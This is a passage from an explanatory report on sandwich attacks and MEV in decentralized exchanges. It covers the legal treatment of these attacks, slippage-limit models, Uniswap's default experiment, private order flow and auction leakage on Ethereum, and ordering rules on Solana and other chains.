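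*Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that Clarke called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, who exploited the crypto exchange Mango Markets in 2022 and whose charges were overturned in 2025 on similar reasoning. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a group that campaigns on cryptocurrency policy, had worried that the prosecution's "honest validator" theory would let the government write a code of conduct for validators.

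The ruling makes it harder to prosecute ordinary sandwich attacks as wire fraud. Grieve and Seira had distinguished searchers, who follow the protocol's understood rules, from the brothers, who were accused of exploiting a bug. If even the brothers' scheme involved no misrepresentation, it's hard to see how a sandwich attack would. But Clarke ruled only on the charges before her, and said she wasn't deciding whether the conduct was "right or moral" or whether it broke other laws. She also noted that the trades didn't take place on a regulated market with rules against them, but a legislature could still write such rules.

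The European Union has gone further in treating MEV as possible abuse. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA) includes rules against market abuse, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) advises national regulators on how to detect it. A 2024 ESMA draft, quoted by Ledger Insights, gives reordering transactions to front-run someone as an example of what "may suggest the existence of market abuse". Paradigm objected to how ESMA characterized MEV. The later guidelines still list MEV and front-running among the blockchain practices that supervisors should take into account, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *Fighting Market Abuse in Crypto Assets* (2025).

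A practice isn't automatically illegal just because regulators should watch for it. ESMA's *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025) also defines MEV broadly enough to include harmless back-runs, so a sensible ban would have to be narrower.

Enforcement would be another problem. Heimbach, Schertenleib and Wattenhofer argue that legal bans don't work on decentralized exchanges because the participants are anonymous and there is no central authority. This is convincing for searchers, who can operate from a new address at any time, but less so for builders, since a regulator would need to reach only a few of them to affect most blocks.

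Grieve and Seira prefer to leave the problem to the market, which they call self-correcting, and the fall in losses since late 2024 is some evidence for their view. Heimbach, Schertenleib and Wattenhofer tested the idea in a model with two pools, one that prevents sandwich attacks and one that allows them. Liquidity providers choose the pool that earns them more in fees, and attackers pay fees too. When traders who ignore the risk of attack place less than 1% of orders, liquidity providers tend to prefer the protected pool, though often by a small margin. When such traders place about 10%, liquidity providers tend to stay in the unprotected pool.

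## Slippage limits

A fixed order already has one defense, the slippage limit, so traders don't have to wait for exchanges or regulators to act. The limit caps the loss but doesn't secure a good price, and the sandwiched trader in the earlier example received exactly the minimum the limit allowed.

The limit also doesn't protect against a poor quote, because the tolerance is measured from the quoted amount even when other exchanges would give more. And because the order's minimum is a fixed amount, a searcher can take the gain when the price moves in the trader's favor. If the pool's price for ETH falls by 1% before the 10,000 USDC order executes, the trader should get about 5 ETH instead of 4.9505, but a searcher can still push the payout down to 4.9010, which is 2% less than the trader should get.

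A tighter slippage limit reduces how much a more capable trader can take from an order, but it cancels more trades because other people's orders move the price a little in most busy blocks. The trader still pays a network fee for a canceled trade, as the exchange PancakeSwap warns its users, and then has to try again at the new price.

### The sandwich game

Heimbach and Wattenhofer treat this choice as a game. The trader moves first by sending an order with a tolerance. A bot reads the order, then decides whether to attack and how large a front-run to use. The model is deliberately pessimistic for the trader. It assumes that the third player, the miner, works with the bot, and that the bot has unlimited funds and pays only the network's minimum fee.

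The bot attacks only if it can earn more than its two transactions cost, and the most it can take is roughly the tolerance times the value of the order. An attack therefore stops paying once

τ ≤ 2b/v,

where b is the network fee for one swap and v is the value of the tokens the trader expects to receive.

A trader who worried only about bots could set the tolerance to zero, but then almost any price movement would cancel the order. Heimbach and Wattenhofer estimate the expected cost of failure as

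p/(1 − p) × (0.375b + mv).

Here p is the chance that an attempt fails at a given tolerance, and m is the average fraction by which the price has moved against the trader when it fails. The first factor is the average number of failed attempts before one succeeds. A failed swap uses about a quarter as much computation as a successful one, so it costs 0.25b. The other 0.125b allows for a rise in the network's minimum fee, which can go up by 12.5% from one block to the next.

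Loosening the tolerance lowers this cost but raises τv, the most a sandwich could take. Their algorithm compares the two:

1. Estimate the chance of failure at each tolerance from price changes over the pool's last 2,000 blocks, or about seven hours.
2. Find the tolerance at which the expected cost of failure equals the possible loss to a sandwich.
3. If this is below 2b/v, set the tolerance just under 2b/v. Attacks then don't pay and retries stay cheap.
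4. Otherwise, use the tolerance from step 2 and accept that an attack may be profitable.

They tested it on eight Uniswap pools over 120,000 blocks in January 2021, simulating one trade at each of five sizes in every block. They compared it with Uniswap's default at the time, a fixed 0.5%. The table gives the results for the busiest pool, which traded USDC against ETH, with a network fee of $4 per swap.

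| Trade size | Break-even tolerance (2b/v) | Failed at 0.5% | Attackable at 0.5% | Failed with algorithm | Attackable with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 80% | 253 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $100 | 8% | 253 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 0.8% | 253 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| $10,000 | 0.08% | 253 | 119,747 | 6,814 | 0 |
| $100,000 | 0.008% | 253 | 119,747 | 14,697 | 101,371 |

A fixed 0.5% slippage limit is far too strict for a $10 trade, which no bot would find worth attacking at any realistic setting, and far too loose for a $10,000 one. It suits a $1,000 trade only while network fees stay near $4. If fees fall to $2, the break-even tolerance for that trade drops to 0.4%, and the 0.5% default becomes too loose.

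The algorithm's results also depended on the pool. In the USDC–ETH pool, 5.7% of $10,000 trades failed at least once, but only 52 of the 120,000 failed in a quieter pool for a token called LINK. Many blocks contained no LINK trades, so the price often didn't move. Of $100,000 trades, the algorithm left 84% open to attack in the USDC–ETH pool and less than 3% in the LINK pool.

Across all eight pools, the algorithm avoided every attack on trades of up to $10,000. The median Uniswap trade in 2020 was $634, so on these figures most traders could have protected themselves by changing only their slippage limit.

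The average $10,000 trade in the USDC–ETH pool lost about $51 with the fixed 0.5% tolerance and $1.44 with the algorithm. This gap is probably overstated, because Heimbach and Wattenhofer count a trade as attacked whenever τv reaches the bot's $8 in network fees, ignoring the fee the bot pays to the pool. A $10,000 purchase from a pool holding 50 million USDC is below the earlier break-even point of about 0.3% of the pool's USDC, so it would be safe at any tolerance.

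Another of their assumptions biases the results against the algorithm. Their totals imply that each failed attempt at a $10,000 trade cost about $22, with only a dollar or two going to network fees and the rest coming from the price moving against the trader. But the tight limit didn't cause that movement, and a trader with a looser limit would have bought at the worse price straight away.

In *A Short Note on Setting Swap Parameters*, Shah, Baker and colleagues (2023) instead assume that the price is as likely to rise as to fall, so on average a retry costs only another network fee. If g is the fee for one attempt and F is the chance that it succeeds, the trader expects to pay g/F in total fees. At a 94% success rate and a $4 fee, that comes to $4.26, or 26 cents more than if the trade never failed. This seems closer to the true cost of a tight limit, although a trader who keeps missing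 a steadily rising price may pay more than this average.

### The break-even tolerance for a 10,000 USDC order

The sandwich profit formula given earlier, which Lin and colleagues also derive, can give the exact break-even tolerance for the running example. Setting the profit equal to the searcher's transaction cost c and solving for τ gives

τ = cX / [q(X + q − c)].

With 1,000,000 USDC in the pool, an order of 10,000 USDC and a cost of 8 USDC, the highest slippage tolerance that deters an attack is 0.079%, almost the same as the simpler rule's 0.08%. Adding Uniswap v2's 0.3% pool fee raises this limit to about 0.114%. A trader who chose 1% has set a tolerance nearly nine times the limit.

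The break-even tolerance shrinks along with network fees, which have fallen a lot. Heimbach and colleagues found that two bots attacking private Ethereum orders in 2024 spent 53% and 86% of their gross profits on fees, while two that were active into 2026 spent 30% and 37%. They think lower network fees probably explain the difference. In the mispriced NSWP attack described earlier, the bot paid $1.22 in fees.

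At a cost of $1.22, the example order would need a tolerance of about 0.017%. In Heimbach and Wattenhofer's data, the busiest pool moved against a $10,000 trade by 0.03% or more in about one block in ten, so a 0.017% limit would have failed more often. Cheap transactions help traders in most ways, but they make it harder for a limit to deter attacks on large orders. Cheaper retries offset some of this.

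### Splitting a trade

Another option is to split the order into smaller parts. Heimbach and Wattenhofer recommend this for very large trades, crediting an earlier thesis by Patrick Züst. Shah and colleagues worked out how large the parts should be. For each possible size, they find the best slippage tolerance and calculate what the trader can expect to receive after fees, then choose the size that gives the most per dollar traded. With smaller parts, the trader loses less to price movement and bots but pays more in network fees.

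The best size for each part of a split order depends on the pool and the network fee, not on the total amount swapped, so a trader swapping ten times as much should send ten times as many parts. Shah and colleagues assume that the trader sends the parts one after another and that the pool recovers in between. They describe the result as theoretical and say it needs calibrating before use.

In the example, splitting the order into four purchases of 2,500 USDC would keep each one below the 3,020 USDC at which attacks become profitable. If the pool returned to its starting price after each purchase, the four would return 4.9726 ETH in total, compared with 4.9358 ETH for a single order without an attack, a gain of about $74.

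The pool wouldn't recover completely, though, because arbitrageurs also pay the 0.3% fee and stop selling ETH to the pool once its price is within about 0.3% of the price elsewhere. That reduces the gain to roughly $50. If the pool didn't recover between purchases, four purchases would cost almost exactly as much as one large one.

But a trader who splits an order into four parts pays three more network fees, or $12 at $4 each, and waits at least three more blocks, during which the market may move. Sending all four parts at once would save time but lose the protection, because a searcher can place one front-run before the whole group and one back-run after it.

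CLVR is a proposed rule for ordering trades so that the price stays close to where it started. In simulations for *CLVR Ordering of Transactions on AMMs* (2024), traders got better prices on average by splitting their trades into smaller ones. This result depends on the rule alternating small purchases with small sales, and the comparison leaves out the extra network fees.

Splitting has a practical advantage over many other protections because an exchange's website can do it without asking users to trust another company. Baker, Shah and colleagues make this point in *Understanding Optimal Swap Behavior for Mempool Transactions* (2023) and argue that better tools matter because most people send swaps with the default settings.

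### Who chooses the limit

The evidence that software chooses most people's limits is good but not uniform. *High-Frequency Trading on Decentralized On-Chain Exchanges* (2020) found that most Uniswap traders had a tolerance of about 1%, the default at the time. The most useful evidence comes from *The Power of Default* (2024), in which Chemaya, Liu and colleagues used a later change to that default as a natural experiment.

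On March 16, 2023, Uniswap began replacing its fixed 0.5% default with one calculated for each trade. The new default was the network fee divided by the value of the trade, kept between 0.1% and 5%. Without those bounds, it would be b/v, half of Heimbach and Wattenhofer's break-even tolerance, so it should deter attacks on its own. The lower bound leaves larger orders exposed. Sushiswap, an exchange built from a copy of Uniswap's code, kept its 0.5% default and served as the control.

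A transaction contains the minimum payout but not the percentage tolerance used to set it, so Chemaya and colleagues first had to work out each trader's tolerance. They ran their own Ethereum node, recorded when each order reached the mempool, and calculated what the pool would have quoted at that moment. This gave them tolerances for about 1.19 million swaps on Uniswap and 19,000 on Sushiswap.

Before the change, 24% of the Uniswap orders and 67% of the Sushiswap orders used the default limit of 0.5%. These figures include orders from bots as well as people. Once Uniswap had fully switched, only 4.7% of its orders still used 0.5%, which suggests that about four in five of the earlier 0.5% orders had followed the default.

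The table shows traders' losses in cents per $100 traded, including both sandwich attacks and network fees on failed trades.

| Exchange | Traders | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniswap | All | 3.71 | 1.68 | 54.7% |
| Uniswap | Default setting | 13.66 | 1.37 | 90.0% |
| Sushiswap | All | 8.16 | 7.06 | 13.5% |
| Sushiswap | Default setting | 13.69 | 13.02 | 4.9% |

If Uniswap's losses would otherwise have fallen by 13.5%, as Sushiswap's did, the new default reduced them by about 48%, a large effect for a setting many users probably never looked at. On both exchanges, users who kept the default had been losing much more than the average trader. Chemaya and colleagues think this may be because attackers targeted them.

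The 90% figure is less certain. The "default" groups before and after the change contain different orders, and the later group includes any order whose tolerance was within 20% of the estimated default. The study also covers less than two weeks after the full switch and only actively traded pools of well-known tokens. But given the control group, a general fall in attacks is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

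In March, Uniswap and Sushiswap traders lost about $79,000 in network fees on orders that the slippage limit canceled, but $16.6 million to sandwich attacks. In 81% of successful Uniswap trades, the price hadn't moved unexpectedly. Chemaya and colleagues conclude that even a 0.1% limit may be higher than necessary.

### Current settings

According to Uniswap's help page, its website now sets the tolerance automatically between 0.5% and 5%, depending on network costs and the size of the swap. The minimum is five times what it was in the 2023 experiment and equal to the old fixed default. If the formula is otherwise unchanged, every swap above $200 with a $1 network fee gets a tolerance of 0.5%, as it did under the fixed default.

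For the 10,000 USDC order in the example pool, a 0.5% tolerance would let a searcher make about 35 USDC before transaction costs, compared with 7 USDC at 0.1%. Uniswap doesn't explain the higher floor on that page. It might make sense if most orders now avoid the public mempool, because a loose limit is less dangerous when searchers can't see the order. But we can't judge how well the current setting works from the losses measured in 2023.

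Other software gives the same trader quite different limits:

- Uniswap's wallet app chooses between 0.5% and 5.5%, and allows custom settings of up to 20%.
- PancakeSwap divides the network fee by the value of the tokens received, with bounds of 0.5% and 5%. It turned this on automatically, even for users who had set their own limit. On layer 2 networks, which process transactions more cheaply on top of another blockchain, it keeps the user's previous setting or defaults to 0.5%.
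- Slingshot's *Understanding slippage* gives a default of 3% on every blockchain except Solana, where the trading app sets the limit automatically. At 3%, a searcher could make roughly 210 USDC from the example order if it were public.
- Jupiter, a large trading service on Solana, adjusts the tolerance for volatility by default, according to DEXTools' *How to Set Slippage Tolerance on Any DEX (2026)*, a guide from a company that sells trading tools.

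Uniswap's *How to Minimize Slippage on Your Swaps* (2025) encourages traders to adjust the limit themselves. It suggests 1% or more for a new token with only $50,000 in its pool, and 0.05% for swapping $100,000 between two dollar-pegged tokens in a pool of more than $10 million. These limits reflect how much each price is likely to move, but the trader swapping the new token is also much easier to sandwich, because their order is large relative to the pool. 1inch's *What is slippage* argues that software should recalculate the limit for each swap, because a fixed limit will eventually be unsuited to market conditions.

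Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment on these newer settings. *Quantifying Sub-Optimality in Routing for Automated Market Makers* (2026) compares sandwich attacks across routers, the programs that choose which pools an order will use. By dollar value, attacks were concentrated in orders from Uniswap's Universal Router and from versions of two competitors, 1inch and Odos. Orders from CoW Swap, which settles them in batches, had almost none. But these services differ both in the limits they set and in whether they expose orders to the public, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

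## Private order flow on Ethereum

Traders can hide an order from most searchers by sending it to block builders through a private service instead of the public mempool. According to *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, private channels carried 85% of trades and 95% of trading volume on Ethereum's exchanges in March 2026. Heimbach and colleagues find that the public share of trades fell from 60% in mid-2023 to less than 20% by mid-2026.

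These figures include trades by professional bots, known as searchers. *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?* (Pahari and Canidio, 2025) notes that searchers typically send their own trades privately, so the share of ordinary traders who do so is probably lower than 85%.

### From wallet to block

A trader can switch to a private route by changing the wallet's RPC, the address to which it sends transactions. The 10,000 USDC order from the earlier examples then passes through several hands:

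1. The wallet or trading app builds the order, so the company that runs it may be able to read the order first.
2. A private submission service receives the signed order, and its operator can read all of it.
3. If the service runs an order-flow auction, searchers see some or all of the order and bid to trade right after it.
4. Builders receive the whole order in readable form and try it out in their candidate blocks.
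5. A relay, which stands between builders and validators, receives those blocks, runs them to check that they are valid, and offers the highest bid to the validator.
6. The validator signs without seeing the contents. The relay then completes the block, and everyone can read it.

The order may pass through the fifth step many times, because builders keep revising their blocks until the slot ends. In Pahari and Canidio's data, one relay with about 5% of the market received an average of 539 candidate blocks per slot.

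The number of builders who see the order depends on the service. By default, Flashbots sends orders only to its own builder and keeps trying for 25 blocks, or about five minutes, according to Flashbots' *Settings Guide*. A builder that wins a quarter of all blocks would need four blocks on average, or 48 seconds, to include an order that no other builder has. Sending the order to more builders is faster, but the trader then has to trust all of them.

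Some private orders end up in the public mempool. Flashbots has an optional setting that publishes an order if it hasn't been included after 25 blocks, or when the next validator doesn't accept builders' blocks. Pahari and Canidio found 12 trades that only one builder had at first but that later appeared in the public mempool, where a bot sandwiched one of them. They suspect that a private service gave the trades to a single builder, then published them when that builder failed to win the block.

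### What an auction discloses

Direct private submission hides the whole order from searchers, but the trader gets no rebate. MEVBlocker offers this as its "full privacy" option. An order-flow auction discloses part of the order so that searchers can bid for the back-run.

In the earlier example without fees, the 10,000 USDC purchase left 99 USDC for a back-runner. Suppose the winning searcher bids 90 USDC. Under the rules in MEVBlocker's *Order flow auction*, the builder must return 90% of the bid, or 81 USDC, to the trader and pay the other 9 to the validator. Flashbots uses the same split by default.

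Auctions can hide some of an order's details because a back-runner needs to know less than a front-runner. A back-runner's program can read the pool's balances just after the order executes and calculate its trade then, so it mainly needs to know which pool to watch. A front-runner has to choose its trade before the order executes, so it needs to know the order's direction and have some idea of its size and slippage tolerance.

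| Service | Which searchers can watch | What they see by default | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct private submission | None | Nothing | The operator and builders keep the order secret |
| MEV-Share (Flashbots) | Anyone | A fingerprint of the order and the pool it will use | Missing details |
| MEVBlocker | Anyone | Most of the order, without its signature or slippage tolerance | Decoy orders |
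| Blink | Approved searchers | The full order, but not the signed copy | Vetting |

MEV-Share lets the sender choose which "hints" about an order to disclose, from its fingerprint alone to every field except the signature. Flashbots' *MEV-Share* says that disclosing more hints can increase the refund but reduce privacy. MEV-Share's fast mode is designed to offer both a higher refund and more privacy. Since September 2025, a few searchers have received full orders inside secure hardware, which is meant to let their programs use the information without revealing it early enough for anyone to front-run the order.

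MEVBlocker mixes real orders with AI-generated fakes. A searcher who front-runs a fake is left holding tokens whose price no victim's trade will raise. MEVBlocker acknowledges that it can't stop searchers from misusing the orders they see, so it relies on making misuse risky. *Customize transaction sharing* warns that the fakes may be less convincing for orders from complex trading services such as 1inch Fusion and UniswapX, so MEVBlocker offers a curated list of searchers for those orders.

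With Blink, everything depends on choosing honest searchers and catching any who cheat. Merkle, a similar service, merged with it in 2026.

### Rebates in practice

The rebates are often zero. Vinyas and Janicot (2025), in *Private MEV Protection RPCs*, tested four services by sending 273 transactions through each at the same time, between December 2024 and January 2025. None of the 43 swaps between ETH and USDC produced a back-run, because those pools were too large for the test trades to unbalance. Only about a quarter of all of the roughly 120 swaps produced a back-run through either service being compared.

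MEVBlocker returned an average of 0.0035 ETH per swap, which would be $7 at the example pool's price of 2,000 USDC. Flashbots returned 0.0009 ETH in the detailed results, though the paper's summary gives 0.0016. Searchers also back-ran orders sent through Blink and Merkle, but the test wallets received nothing because both services kept the money unless the sender had registered for a key. Successful transactions took an average of 1.3 to 1.9 blocks to be included, depending on the service, and MEVBlocker was the fastest.

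Vinyas and Janicot work for CoW DAO, the organization behind MEVBlocker, and their sample is small. They also report that swaps through Flashbots got prices 0.21% worse than swaps through MEVBlocker. However, the copies of each swap traded in the same market, so the first to land would have left a worse price for the others, and the fastest service would have looked better on price even if it offered no other advantage.

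### Attacks on private orders

Bots sandwich private orders, but far less often than public ones. Heimbach and colleagues count 30,607 attacks on private Ethereum orders from July 2023 to June 2026, compared with 1.79 million on public orders. The private attacks earned about $622,000 before fees and $255,000 after.

Seven bots made all 30,607 attacks, and one operator probably controls all seven. The first six operated one after another, with each handover taking place within a single week, and all seven have similar code. One account deployed contracts for six of them and funded the account that deployed the seventh.

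The study found so few attackers partly because of how it counted them. Heimbach and colleagues included only bots that had attacked private orders at least 100 times and for which at least two-thirds of attacks hit only private orders. Without the two-thirds rule, 31 bots would have qualified. So one operator seems to dominate among bots that specialize in attacking private orders, but other bots attack some too.

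A typical public sandwich attack has nothing between its three trades. In the private attacks, the median gap was 58 transactions between the front-run and the victim, and 131 between the victim and the back-run. This is likely because the auctions withhold the order's signature and reject harmful bids, so an attacker can't bundle the order with its own trades and has to send them separately, hoping they land on either side. About 8% of the private attacks lost money even before fees, compared with 1% of public ones.

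Attacks also came in waves. The first began in mid-2024 and averaged 96 attacks per active day. The second began in August 2025 and averaged 59, but the weekly average spiked to 698 a day in April 2026.

The attacks were spread across builders roughly in proportion to the blocks they produced. Titan, the largest builder, had between 1.13 and 1.24 times its expected share in the months with the most attacks. Builders were obvious suspects because they can read every order they receive, but this distribution is good evidence against a builder attacking orders in its own blocks. It is weaker evidence against a builder leaking orders to a searcher, because the searcher's trades could land in any builder's block.

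### Clues in the auction data

Heimbach and colleagues next checked whether the victims' orders had passed through an auction. Of the 39,461 victims of successful and failed attacks, 62.7% appeared in the data of at least one service, and more than half of those appeared in the data of two or more.

Private orders can plausibly leak in two ways. The first can occur when a wallet or app sends the same order to several auctions, perhaps to get it into a block sooner. Each auction hides some of the order's details, but a searcher who watches both MEV-Share and MEVBlocker can sometimes match their entries, and so learn that an order is real and combine what each service discloses. This pair accounted for most of the matched victims up to February 2025.

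The second leak is simpler, because approved Blink searchers already have enough information to plan a sandwich attack. From August 2025 onward, 86% of matched victims appeared in Blink's data, and 46% appeared only there.

These matches show that someone could have learned of an order through an auction, but not that the attacker did. The same order may have leaked elsewhere, and some victims may have been bystanders who happened to trade between an attacker's two trades. Nearly a third of victims were caught in the same sandwich as at least one other victim.

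The comparison between services is also uneven. The Blink data start only in August 2025 and come from BuilderNet, a group of builders that includes Flashbots. Flashbots competes with Blink and employs one of the study's authors. The other 37.3% of victims may have used an auction not covered by the data.

A useful test would compare the victims with private orders that nobody attacked. If 60% of those unattacked orders had also passed through an auction, the 62.7% figure would be little evidence of where the leak was. Heimbach and colleagues make this kind of comparison for builders but don't report one for auctions.

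Heimbach and colleagues found that 68% of victims traded in the only active pool for their pair of tokens. This makes a back-run less likely, since a searcher would need a longer route through other tokens to profit from the price difference. Among the 31,259 victims whose front-run was in the same block, the researchers could confirm a direct back-run that covered its network fees for only 484, or 1.5%. Most of these traders would have been better off if no searcher had seen their orders, because they had little or no rebate to gain.

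MEVBlocker says it already withholds orders that are unlikely to attract a back-run. Heimbach and colleagues recommend that other auctions do the same, and that services check whether their disclosures remain safe when an order goes through several services.

### Discarded blocks

Private orders can also become public by accident. Ethereum's validators vote on each new block, and a block that arrives too late may not get enough votes. The network then discards it, and its transactions have to wait for another block. Other computers have already received the discarded block, so anyone who kept a copy can read the private orders in it.

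Heimbach and colleagues examined 9,297 discarded blocks from January 2024 to June 2026. The blocks exposed 56,730 private trades, and bots sandwiched 2,875 of these, or about 5%, when the trades were included in later blocks. The true number is probably higher, since they could recover the contents of only about two-thirds of the discarded blocks they identified.

In most of these attacks, the order had also reappeared in the public mempool before it landed. The typical attacker in these cases made one cent after fees, because many searchers could see the order and bid against one another. When the order never reappeared there, only bots that monitored discarded blocks knew about it, and the typical attack made $37. Attackers paid 76% of their gains in fees when the order reappeared and 11% when it did not. These results fit the auction model described earlier.

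### Why another study counted more

*Sandwiched and Silent* reports 2,932 attacks on private orders in November and December 2024. At that rate, there would be nearly 53,000 in three years. The paper estimates that traders lost $409,236 in total, with a median loss of $27 and an average of $137. The dollar figures are somewhat uncertain, because the largest profit from an attack ($37,965) was much higher than the largest loss to a victim ($2,745). The attacker might have had another source of profit in that case, or the data service might have mispriced a token.

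Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer attacks in the same months. They attribute part of the gap to outages at Mempool Dumpster, an archive of the public mempool. Both studies treat an order as private if nobody recorded it in the public mempool beforehand, so a public order sent during an outage can be misclassified as private. Heimbach and colleagues excluded hours with poor data and checked the remaining data against a second collection.

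The two studies also counted different bots. In *Sandwiched and Silent*, one bot made 65% of the attacks. A public block explorer links its address to jaredfromsubway.eth, the bot that dominated attacks on public orders. Heimbach and colleagues' two-thirds rule would exclude such a bot even if some of its victims really were private. The same bot led attacks on both public and "private" orders, which also suggests that some of the "private" victims were public orders that the archive had missed.

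One difference has the opposite effect. *Sandwiched and Silent* looked only for attacks in which the same sender made both trades in one block, while Heimbach and colleagues allowed up to five blocks between the trades. More than 40% of the private attacks Heimbach and colleagues found spanned more than one block, so the method in *Sandwiched and Silent* would have missed them.

*Sandwiched and Silent* followed 36,205 traders after a sandwich attack first hit one of their public orders. Within 60 days, 37% had used a private channel for the first time. The share rose with further attacks, to 54% after the seventh. About 7.5% made no transactions in the 60 days after the first attack, but many others traded again the same day.

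The paper interprets the move to private channels as learning, but it doesn't compare victims with similar traders who weren't attacked. The private share of all Ethereum transactions rose from 32% to 50% between November 2024 and February 2025, so many traders would have switched anyway. Those who switched had lost about as much as those who didn't. If people were reacting to their losses, the bigger losers would probably have switched more often. Some may have switched only because their wallet started using private channels.

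### How much an order can reveal

Auction designers have to decide which details of an order are safe to disclose. Lin and colleagues answer this for an order's size, using a model of a constant-product pool without fees. Searchers know the order's direction and slippage tolerance but only a range for its size, so the winning searcher must choose a front-run that won't cancel the order at any size in that range.

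A searcher's guaranteed profit provably depends only on the smallest order in the range. The same front-run reduces a small order's payout by a slightly larger percentage than a large order's. In the pool with 1,000,000 USDC, a front-run of 5,000 USDC reduces the payout of a very small order by 0.993% and that of a 100,000 USDC order by 0.948%. A front-run that stays within the smallest order's tolerance therefore also stays within every larger order's tolerance. The searcher also earns more from larger orders, so the smallest order gives it the least profit.

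If the smallest possible size is ℓ, the guaranteed profit before costs is

τℓ(X + ℓ)/(X + τℓ).

This is the earlier sandwich formula with ℓ in place of the order's actual size. As before, X is the pool's USDC and τ is the tolerance. Setting the profit equal to the attack's cost c and solving for ℓ gives the threshold

λ = ½ [ √((X − c)² + 4cX/τ) − (X − c) ],

which is close to c/τ when the cost is small compared with the pool.

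With a 1% tolerance and a cost of 100 USDC, the threshold is about 9,900 USDC. A service could reveal that an order is between 2,000 and 50,000 USDC, because an attacker's guaranteed profit of about 20 USDC wouldn't cover the cost. Revealing that the order is between 12,000 and 15,000 USDC would guarantee a profit of about 121 USDC and make the attack worthwhile. At the earlier cost of 8 USDC, the threshold drops to about 800 USDC. Pool fees raise the threshold, so the formula is conservative.

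Hiding an order's size removes the guaranteed profit, but a searcher can still profit on average. Suppose the size is completely hidden, but everyone knows that three-quarters of orders are for 1,000 USDC and the rest are for 50,000. A front-run of about 5,038 USDC won't cause an order with a 1% tolerance to be cancelled, whatever its size. After the cost of 100 USDC, the searcher loses about 90 on each small order but makes about 412 on each large one, for an average profit of about 36. The losing attacks in Heimbach and colleagues' data suggest that real attackers accept such gambles.

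Hiding an order's direction gives more protection. A searcher who buys ETH first makes the price worse for someone buying ETH but better for someone selling it. Lin and colleagues prove that no single first trade can front-run both the buyer and the seller. MEV-Share's default hints reveal the pool but don't state the direction, so an order should be well protected if it doesn't leak anywhere else.

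Hiding the tolerance, as MEVBlocker does, helps less. A searcher can plan for the lowest tolerance the trader may plausibly have chosen, and many wallets use the same few defaults. If the searcher assumes at least 0.5%, the threshold in the 100 USDC example rises from 9,900 to about 19,600 USDC. The higher threshold helps medium-sized orders but won't stop attacks on the largest.

### The case for going private

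For ordinary traders, the protection is probably worth much more than the rebates. Heimbach and colleagues count 2,581 attacks on private orders in March 2026. At their three-year average of $20 per attack, attackers took about $52,000 before fees. The corrected losses in *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* imply that about $35 billion of trading went through private channels in a month. Attackers therefore took roughly 15 cents per $100,000 traded privately, compared with the earlier estimate of $74 for public orders.

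This comparison is rough because it uses attackers' gains in place of victims' losses, misses attacks by less specialized bots, and counts a lot of professional trading that was never at much risk. But even if ordinary traders made up only a tenth of the private volume and suffered all the attacks, they would have lost about $1.50 per $100,000 traded.

Private submission also makes tight slippage limits cheaper. By default, Flashbots leaves an order that would fail out of the block, so the trader pays no network fee. The order can still go through if the price returns to within the limit before Flashbots stops submitting it.

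Traders who send orders privately depend on companies whose conduct they can't easily check. A trader who gets a poor price can't tell whether the app, the auction, a searcher or a builder leaked the order. Encrypted mempools would reduce this dependence by hiding an order until the network has fixed its position in the block, but for now Ethereum traders mostly rely on trust.

Private orders also help explain why so few companies build Ethereum's blocks. Suppose two builders have public orders that pay 0.10 ETH in fees, and one also has a private order that pays 0.02 ETH. The builder without the private order can't bid more than 0.10 ETH without losing money, so the other can win by bidding slightly more and keep most of the 0.02 ETH. Senders who want their transactions included quickly then have a reason to choose the builder that wins most often, which adds to its advantage.

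Pahari and Canidio examined both winning and losing blocks to measure the importance of exclusive transactions, meaning those that only one builder had. Over eight minutes on December 3, 2024, these made up 12% of the included transactions they could classify but paid 77% to 84% of the fees. Only about 7% or 8% of that value came from senders who always used the same builder. The sample is short and comes from a single relay. Much of the value probably came from trading bots, since ordinary users have little reason to give a valuable order to just one builder. Private protection for ordinary traders may therefore contribute less to the concentration than the totals suggest.

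Block building is concentrated. In Heimbach and colleagues' data, which run to 2026, Titan built 48% of blocks, the members of BuilderNet about 24%, and Quasar 15%. A new builder needs private orders to win blocks, but most senders won't trust it with their orders until it wins blocks.

Vinyas and Janicot argue that builders follow the auctions' rules because a builder that lost access to private orders might stop winning blocks. This threat is convincing against a small builder but much less so against Titan, because an auction that cut Titan off would miss nearly half of all blocks, and its users would wait about twice as long for their trades.

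## Ordering rules and restricted visibility on other blockchains

Some blockchains build protection against front-running into the network itself, so traders don't have to find a private route as they do on Ethereum. A network can limit who sees pending orders, how block producers arrange them, or both. Heimbach and Wattenhofer (2022) give a useful standard for judging these designs in *Preventing Transaction Reordering Manipulations in Decentralized Finance*. They call an ordering fair if nobody can add or leave out transactions after seeing their contents, or place a transaction ahead of one they have already read.

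Heimbach and colleagues looked for sandwich attacks on five such networks from July 2023 to June 2026.

| Network | Who can read a pending order | Who or what sets the sequence | Attacks | Bots | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | The next few validators | The validator making the block | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345.2 million |
| Tron | Anyone | Time of arrival | 38,567 | 12 | $643,000 |
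| Base | One private sequencer | The sequencer | 1,889 | 4 | $2,400 |
| Arbitrum | One private sequencer | The sequencer | 0 | 0 | – |
| Monad (from November 2025) | The next few validators | The validator making the block | 0 | 0 | – |

The Solana total depends on the study's rule that sandwiches make up at least a quarter of a bot's trades. The total would be 15.6 million attacks with a 60% threshold and 34.9 million with a 10% threshold. Solana has far more attacks than the other chains at any of these thresholds.

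Attackers on Solana also paid only 10% of their gross profit in fees, whereas searchers on Ethereum's public mempool give up about 95%. Fewer rivals can see each order on Solana, which probably helps explain the difference.

### Solana's interventions

Solana's validators take turns producing blocks, four slots at a time, and the network sends each order only to the validators whose turns are coming up. The designers chose this mainly for speed, but it also keeps most searchers from seeing the orders.

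Jito, a company whose software many Solana validators run, created an exception to this arrangement. Validators could connect to a Jito relayer that held each incoming transaction for up to 200 milliseconds, during which searchers could read it. Solana in effect had a public mempool for orders sent to those validators. The first attack in Heimbach and colleagues' data was on August 16, 2023. Attacks peaked at about 125,000 a day just before Jito closed the mempool in March 2024, citing "negative externalities impacting users on Solana".

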